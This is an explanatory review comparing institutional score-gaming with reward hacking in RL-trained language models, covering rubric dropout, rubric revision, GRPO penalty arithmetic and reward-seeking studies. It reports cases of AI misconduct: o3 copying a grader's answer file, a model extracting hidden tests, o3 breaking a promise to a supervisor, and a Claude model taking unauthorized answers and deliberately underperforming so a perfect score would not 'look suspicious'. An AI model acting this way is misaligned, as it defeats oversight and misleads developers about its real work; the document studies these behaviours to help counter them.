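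Ederer and colleagues prove that publishing the formula is better if the scorer knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the scorer's desire for balance is weaker than the agent's preference between the tasks. Hiding the weights works best when that preference is slight, when the agent is very risk-averse and measurement is accurate, or when the two measurement errors are nearly always in the same direction. In those cases, if the scorer values balance enough, choosing the weights at random works almost as well as knowing the agent's preference.

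This comparison covers only formulas that are weighted sums after the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published formula could produce the same effort at lower cost, because the agent would not bear the risk of the toss. They prefer random weights partly because such schemes are easier to describe. The products and minimums in the previous section also reward balance without a toss, so a scorer who can use one of them has less reason to hide the formula.

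Law-school rankings show how hard it is to keep a formula hidden. US News ranked schools by a published weighted sum, and schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, creating make-work jobs for their own graduates, and advertising their professors' research. In 2010, US News announced that it would stop being "totally transparent about key methodology details", but in 2013 it still published the main weights: 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' employment and 15% for faculty resources.

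Hiding those four numbers might not have changed much. A dean who knows that employment counts has a reason to create make-work jobs whether its weight is 15% or 25%. Hidden weights discourage gaming only if the dean is unsure which component to favour and prefers a safe rank to a gamble on a higher one. Uncertainty can also weaken the incentive to improve, which may be one reason English ambulance trusts made so little progress on their scorecard target for less urgent calls.

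### Why a trained policy doesn't hedge

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the average reward, which makes a policy like the agent in the first row of the table. Let y be a response, xᵢ(y) its score on component i, and Wᵢ a weight that the developer draws at random without looking at the response. If w̄ᵢ is the average of Wᵢ, then

E[Σ Wᵢxᵢ(y)] = Σ w̄ᵢxᵢ(y) for every response y, and so

E[reward of policy π] = average of Σ w̄ᵢxᵢ(y) over the responses that π produces.

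Randomizing the weights in a plain sum gives the policy the same incentives as fixing each weight at its average. Suppose a coin flip decides whether correctness and format have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 or of 0.2 and 0.8. A policy that writes well-formatted wrong answers gets an average reward of 0.5, the same as if both weights were always 0.5. Its reward varies from one step to the next, but the objective doesn't penalize that variation.

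The equivalence fails if the developer rescales the weights after each draw. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and the software drops one of them at random. Without rescaling, their average weights are 0.45 and 0.05, so correctness still counts nine times as much. If the software divides by the weight that remains, the surviving component always has a weight of 1, and on average the two count equally.

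GRPO has the same effect even if the developer doesn't rescale anything, because it divides by the standard deviation of the remaining reward. In this example, the average advantage equals the one MO-GRPO would give two equally weighted components. That may help when a component has too little influence because its scores barely vary, but here it would strengthen brevity, which a developer worried about short guesses would want to keep weak.

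The algebra also describes only the average update, while a real training run takes a limited number of noisy steps. Over many steps, a policy may learn that the judge accepts any bulleted summary as "well organized". If the software drops that criterion half the time, the trick earns nothing on those steps. Other rewards also become less regular, so dropping criteria helps only if it slows the learning of tricks more than the learning of good answers.

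### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a randomly changing reward formula on medical and science rubrics, which average about 30 and 27 criteria. At each training step, the software removes a random fraction of a prompt's criteria from the reward but keeps at least three. All 16 responses to the prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades each response on every criterion, so dropout needs no extra judging.

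The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on separate benchmarks and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%.

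The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
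| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are fairly convincing because dropout helped in all six comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. The medical gains are much less certain. When the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, slightly below the run without dropout. Nearly all the other settings were run only once.

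Dropout slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. Without dropout, the largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. Stopping the run without dropout near step 200 would have helped more, because its score peaked there at 67.5, about ten points above the later average with dropout.

Duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and the software drops each independently half the time, both are missing only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together. They report that this raised scores in both subjects at every size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain, in the repeated medical setting, comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher than joint dropping.

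### What explains the improvement

Dropout resembles Bentham's unseen examination, but hedging can't explain why it works, because GRPO gives a policy no reason to prefer a safe reward to a risky one. *Rubric Dropout* proves a version of the equivalence above. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies every response's average advantage by 1 − f, so the average advantages keep the same relative sizes.

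The researchers suggest that the noise may matter instead. If the software drops each criterion independently, the variance that this adds to a response's advantage before the division is

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the response's result on it differs from the group's average. Compare a response that gains one point over its group from a single criterion with another that gains a tenth of a point from each of ten. With half the criteria dropped, both have an average advantage of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first response and 0.16 for the second. Tricks aimed at one criterion therefore give the policy a noisier signal than broad improvements do.

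Some results fit this account. Without dropout, science answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all reached the length limit. Outputs stayed more varied in policies trained with dropout. These policies also earned nearly the same reward on the full training rubrics, so dropout didn't simply slow all learning.

Dropout could also work by changing the criteria's effective weights, since GRPO's division by the standard deviation spreads influence differently when some criteria are missing. The researchers also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ. It scored 27.0 in medicine, versus 28.2 for the unmodified method. This suggests that concentrating influence on fewer criteria doesn't help, but the 1.2-point difference is smaller than the gap between the two repeated runs.

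The results therefore support dropout as a way to slow late deterioration, at least in science, but do not establish why it works. A further experiment could test, with little extra computation, whether the benefit comes from noise or from a change in effective weights. Since the judge already grades every criterion, the software could calculate each response's advantage under many random selections of criteria and train on the average. That would keep any change in effective weights but remove most of the noise. If the benefit disappeared, noise would be the better explanation.

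### Rewriting criteria during training

Dropout leaves the criteria unchanged. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects to methods that act only during training because they leave in place the rubric faults that a policy exploits. The stronger judge in the dropout experiment also graded against fixed criteria, so it could miss harm that those criteria didn't cover.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training. For each prompt, the software compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. Another language model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. About eight remain after it removes duplicates. The new criteria can catch unexpected tricks, such as claims in a response that its own advice is the most relevant.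 One added criterion is that the response should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", the same fault that made the medical answers in earlier experiments so long.

On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, a small Qwen model trained with the method had a win rate of 55.0%, compared with 46.4% when trained with fixed human-written rubrics. After a correction for length, the rates were 30.4% and 28.0%, and the untrained model scored 28.2%. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from longer answers.

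Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the training update differs from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding criteria lowers this limit only if they belong to the true goal, and the proof doesn't cover the effect of adding ones that don't.

### Checking revisions before using them

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) try to keep bad revisions out. They start from the problem that the judge often gives credit for content that isn't there. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 70% of the time.

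The judge gives each response three scores per criterion, for meeting the criterion, containing the required content and supporting its claims, and only the lowest counts. Training proceeds in stages, and at the end of each stage the software may change the criteria's weights and wording. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, but never lets an optional criterion outweigh a required one.

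Changing the wording is riskier, because software that learns from the policy's responses might rewrite a criterion to describe what the policy already does. Each proposed revision must therefore agree better than the old wording with a panel of reference judgments on separate responses, and a reviewer model must confirm that it still measures the same thing. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a general remark about regional differences no longer meets the criterion. By the end of training on HealthBench, the software had revised 45% of the criteria.

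On PubMedQA, accuracy was 6 to 20 points higher than with GRPO and an unchanging judge. This is useful evidence because PubMedQA has fixed answers to its biomedical questions, so the result doesn't depend on a rubric. On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reached 13.3 without revising anything. Each configuration had only one run.

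Keeping both the rubric's wording and its weights fixed during training lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.2 points, while removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. But when Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final rubric alone, it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. They suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each one addresses the errors the model makes at that stage. If so, a developer can't publish the last version as a better fixed rubric.

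### Whether revision can teach new tricks

Each new criterion also gives the optimizer a new target. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that revising the criteria can make training worse. They retested the method of Rezaei and colleagues on different prompts with the same Qwen model. The method beat a fixed rubric on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, by 6.8 to 5.3. On InfoBench, which checks detailed instructions, it scored 80.4, compared with 83.3 for the fixed rubric and 78.1 before training. They argue that comparing two of a policy's own responses can pick up accidental differences instead of real ones in quality.

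Their own method compares the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the response exploits a criterion, the software rewrites that criterion or adds a veto that reduces the reward to zero. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric asked only for "a script", and the policy wrote Python code. The new criterion required a broadcast script. When the software finds no exploit, it turns the largest difference in quality between the two answers into a stricter criterion.

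The software needed a reference answer to identify exploits reliably. Stronger judges agreed with 95% of its decisions about exploits when it had one, but with only 65% when it didn't. A veto makes wrong decisions especially harmful. The model trained without a reference answer scored 77.4 on InfoBench, while the same starting model scored 81.2 when trained with a fixed rubric.

Making criteria stricter without repairing exploits also worked only for a while. The model's win rate against the reference answers rose quickly, peaked near step 200 and then fell. With exploit repair alone, the win rate was more stable but levelled off lower. With both, it was still improving at step 300. The decline is consistent with new criteria creating new weaknesses, but Li, Song and colleagues note that the model could instead have been exploiting weaknesses in the original criteria.

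One of their stricter criteria shows how a revision might create a new way to game the score. For a question about music and plant growth, the criterion originally called for "detailed examples and specific studies", but the revision required at least two named studies. A policy that can't look up research could satisfy it by inventing two titles, and a judge that doesn't check them would give full credit. The old criterion was vague, but it gave the policy less reason to make up names.

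Revisions also take effect slowly in this design. The software changes a prompt's rubric after the policy has answered it, so the new version applies only when the prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later. Meanwhile, the policy can practise the same trick on other prompts whose rubrics still reward it. Institutions face a similar delay, and a new rule may not block every way of gaming the score. For example, Humana could still move plans into highly rated contracts after Congress changed the rule on mergers.

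## How policies differ from institutions as optimizers

When Congress changed the rule on mergers, Humana's managers could read the new rule and look for what it still allowed. GRPO involves no reading or planning, so a policy can end up gaming a score without intending to. Institutions sometimes learn by trial and error too, as some LEED designers did, but they don't have to. Some of the tricks and remedies seen in institutions depend on people who plan ahead and worry about getting caught, so they may not apply to trained policies.

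### Fear, law and shame

Economists assume that human agents have their own goals, so an employer has to give them a reason to put its interests first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system's designer chooses its goal, so in principle the two conflict only when the reward differs from what the designer wants. They call a system weakly strategic if it scores well on its own reward at people's expense, and strongly strategic if it could also rewrite that reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. The collapsed mathematics models were at most weakly strategic.

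People also follow rules that nobody wrote into their contracts. If a contract calls for 100 pounds of peas and the supplier delivers rotten ones, custom and the courts can supply the missing requirement that the peas be edible. Nothing comparable fills the gaps in a reward formula. One of Li and colleagues' models answered every problem with a negative constant, whereas a head teacher who told pupils to do that would soon lose the job. A language model does absorb some norms from human writing and earlier training, but reinforcement can erode them if breaking them increases the reward.

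A manager can also respond to a penalty that the institution has never suffered. In training by reinforcement alone, a penalty has no effect until the policy commits the offence and a checker catches it. GRPO also limits the effect of a single penalty. Suppose honest responses earn 0 and a trick earns 1, but a random check catches the trick 1% of the time and changes its reward to −200. The trick then loses about one point on average, which would deter most managers.

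When one response in a group of eight uses the trick, its advantage is 2.65 if the check misses the trick and −2.65 if the check catches it. The size of the penalty doesn't affect these values because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. The average advantage is about 2.6, so training reinforces the trick even though it loses points on average. Without the division, the average advantage would be negative, but the policy would still typically use the trick about 100 times for each penalty. Frequent checks with small penalties should therefore work better on a trained policy than rare checks with severe ones, though none of the experiments described so far tested this.

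### Tricks that a policy never tries

UnitedHealth didn't have to merge contracts at random to discover that merging paid. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the policy sometimes produces. If a trick appears in one response in 10,000 and GRPO samples eight responses to each prompt, the chance that a group contains the trick is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁸ ≈ 0.08%,

or about one group in 1,250. The other groups can't reinforce it. But a training run samples a great many groups. The table gives the chance that a trick appears at least once, assuming that it is equally common on every prompt and that its frequency doesn't change.

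| Amount of training | Trick found once in 10,000 responses | Once in a million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 0.08% | 0.0008% | Below 0.0001% |
| One step with 64 prompts | 5% | 0.05% | Below 0.0001% |
| 300 such steps | Over 99.99% | 14% | 0.015% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses | Over 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The 300-step run has the same size as the medical rubric runs described earlier. It would produce the one-in-10,000 trick about 15 times.

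A few appearances may not be enough for the trick to spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will grow during training. Under GRPO, it gives a behaviour's gain per batch as

gain in log-weight = k × q × Ā,

where q is the share of responses that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Its developers found that predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. They compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs.

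The formula implies that a trick used in one in 10,000 responses gets only a thousandth of the push of one used in one in ten. If the trick's average advantage stays constant, rising from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 takes about half the time it needs to become common. A developer reading a sample of responses would see almost no sign of the trick for most of the run, then a sudden change. This could explain why Li and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model collapsed so late.

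Training can spread a trait that earns no reward itself, whereas a manager would usually need some reason to adopt such a habit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait's average to its covariance with reproductive success, and substitutes reward for reproductive success. Over three GRPO runs, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with measured changes in a model's internal features. So if correct answers happened to contain more self-praise than wrong ones, training could make self-praise more common even though no component of the score rewarded it.

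Managers can also carry out schemes whose first steps cost money, which a policy is less likely to find. If a trick needs two unusual, independent steps that each appear once in 1,000 responses, the whole trick appears once in a million. But if the first step also earns reward by itself, training might make it appear in half of all responses, and the whole trick would then appear once in 2,000. A low starting probability is therefore weak protection when partial versions of the trick earn reward. Some institutional tricks also depend on knowing when scoring takes place, so a policy that gets no sign of this can't copy the banks' year-end cuts.

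Training also narrows what the policy tries. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a case in which a correct strategy loses probability because it is less general than its competitors. The policy then tries it less often, so the strategy has fewer chances to recover. Geodesic, which studies how a model's starting behaviour affects reinforcement learning, uses a toy model to illustrate a similar dynamic, in which strategies that are already likely become more likely. Hospital staff, by contrast, can look up a good procedure they have abandoned.

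### Whether stronger optimizers game more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that agents gamed flawed rewards more as they became more capable, and that the behavior of some shifted abruptly. The tasks were simulations, such as traffic control, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer evidence from language models supports part of the finding.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to find records in a large log, but it instead found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers. The rate of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained with rewards for accuracy and format. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining but was then trained mainly on example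 responses.

This comparison suggests that reinforcement learning increases gaming, but it doesn't isolate the cause. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so it also skipped the training on examples that may have taught DeepSeek-V3 some restraint. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result doesn't fit easily with a simple link between capability and gaming. Its developers' choices after pretraining probably mattered more than its ability.

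Models that used almost no exploits on the standard tasks used more on harder versions, and Thaman infers that their training suppresses gaming only while an honest solution is manageable. This fits the multitask model, where effort moves away from a goal as progress on it gets harder. Closing off the shortcuts cut exploits by 88% without making the models less successful. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so differences between the lowest exploit rates mean little.

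Not all later models cheat less, either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model in the same test setup.

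### Policies that track their grader

A policy can learn a habit that scores well without representing anything about the score, or it can learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call the latter reward-seeking, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever automated process scores the model's outputs. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

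To separate the grader's influence from the users', the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the preferences. If both copies followed the grader, their coding styles would move in opposite directions. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because stating them in the prompt might let a model recognize the test.

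They applied this method to four versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it's unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear in short Python tasks but mixed in longer programming exercises.

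Another test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about task completion didn't make it less honest. The large change came from documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports to regulators, also produced a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

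Like an institution, a policy that tracks its grader can respond to a formula it has learned about, without first discovering by chance how to game it. In the promise test, documents about the grader changed the policy's behaviour, although nobody rewarded the new behaviour. The sampling argument is therefore much weaker for such a policy. Revising the rubric might not help for long either, since the policy could look for gaps in the new version, as Humana did with the new merger rule.

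Deterrence might start to work on such a policy, because it could avoid tricks that it expects a checker to catch. But it could also behave well only when it expects a check, much as nursing homes add staff around inspections. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", a worry shared by managers who alter records.

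### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

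Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates. If all of them use one kind of task, a trick specific to that task gets 1,000 chances to improve. If they are split equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick specific to one kind gets only ten. A habit of working out what the grader checks still gets 1,000, provided that practice on one task fully carries over to the others.

*Physics of RL* works through a toy model of this competition. If p is the chance that a policy reasons about reward, its expected score in an environment is

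p × s_R + (1 − p) × s_L,

where s_R is its average score when it reasons about reward and s_L its average score when it relies on habits specific to that environment. Training raises p while s_R is higher. In a single environment, the specific habits may catch up before p has grown much. With many environments, they improve more slowly relative to a habit that transfers, so reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting probability. The lower that probability, the more environments it takes.

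This depends on reward-seeking having an early advantage and transferring at least as well as the specific habits, which the toy model assumes. Composite rewards may help create that advantage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward adds the number of tests passed to a score from a reward model. A habit of special-casing the tests raises only the number passed, and flattering comments might raise only the reward model's score, but reasoning about the grader could raise both.

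One result already counts against a general trend. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable answers isn't always enough to produce reward-seeking.

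### The case against the comparison

Studies of institutions often begin with a scandal or a suspicion, and few people investigate a score that seems to work, so these cases can't establish how often institutions game their scores. Studies of whole populations suggest that gaming is less widespread than the best-known cases imply. The extra year-end cuts came from banks just below a threshold, and Han and colleagues flagged only 4% of nursing-home records under their stricter test. But subtle gaming also escapes detection, so the research could overstate or understate how common gaming is.

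The experiments on policies have nearly the opposite problem. Researchers mostly used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and often chose rewards because they conflicted with correctness, such as the 3-millisecond reward, which no correct program could earn. A developer would soon notice a model that answers every mathematics problem in nine tokens. The GPT-4o update is better evidence about what gets past a company's checks, but OpenAI published little about the rewards it used. The o3 experiment depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and outsiders can't repeat it without those intermediate versions.

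Even when policies and institutions behave alike, as GRPO and Chicago's schools did with the hardest cases, they may need different remedies. A law requiring schools to help every pupil might change what a head teacher does, but GRPO would need a different reward, calculation or selection of problems.

Researchers could test this more directly by training policies on a copy of an institutional score. For example, they could simulate an ambulance service, reward a policy for reaching 75% of urgent calls within eight minutes, and record what happens to less urgent patients. They could then compare a policy that learns only from the reward with one that is also given the rules. If only the second reproduced the trusts' behaviour, planning would matter more than the formula. None of the experiments described here includes that comparison.
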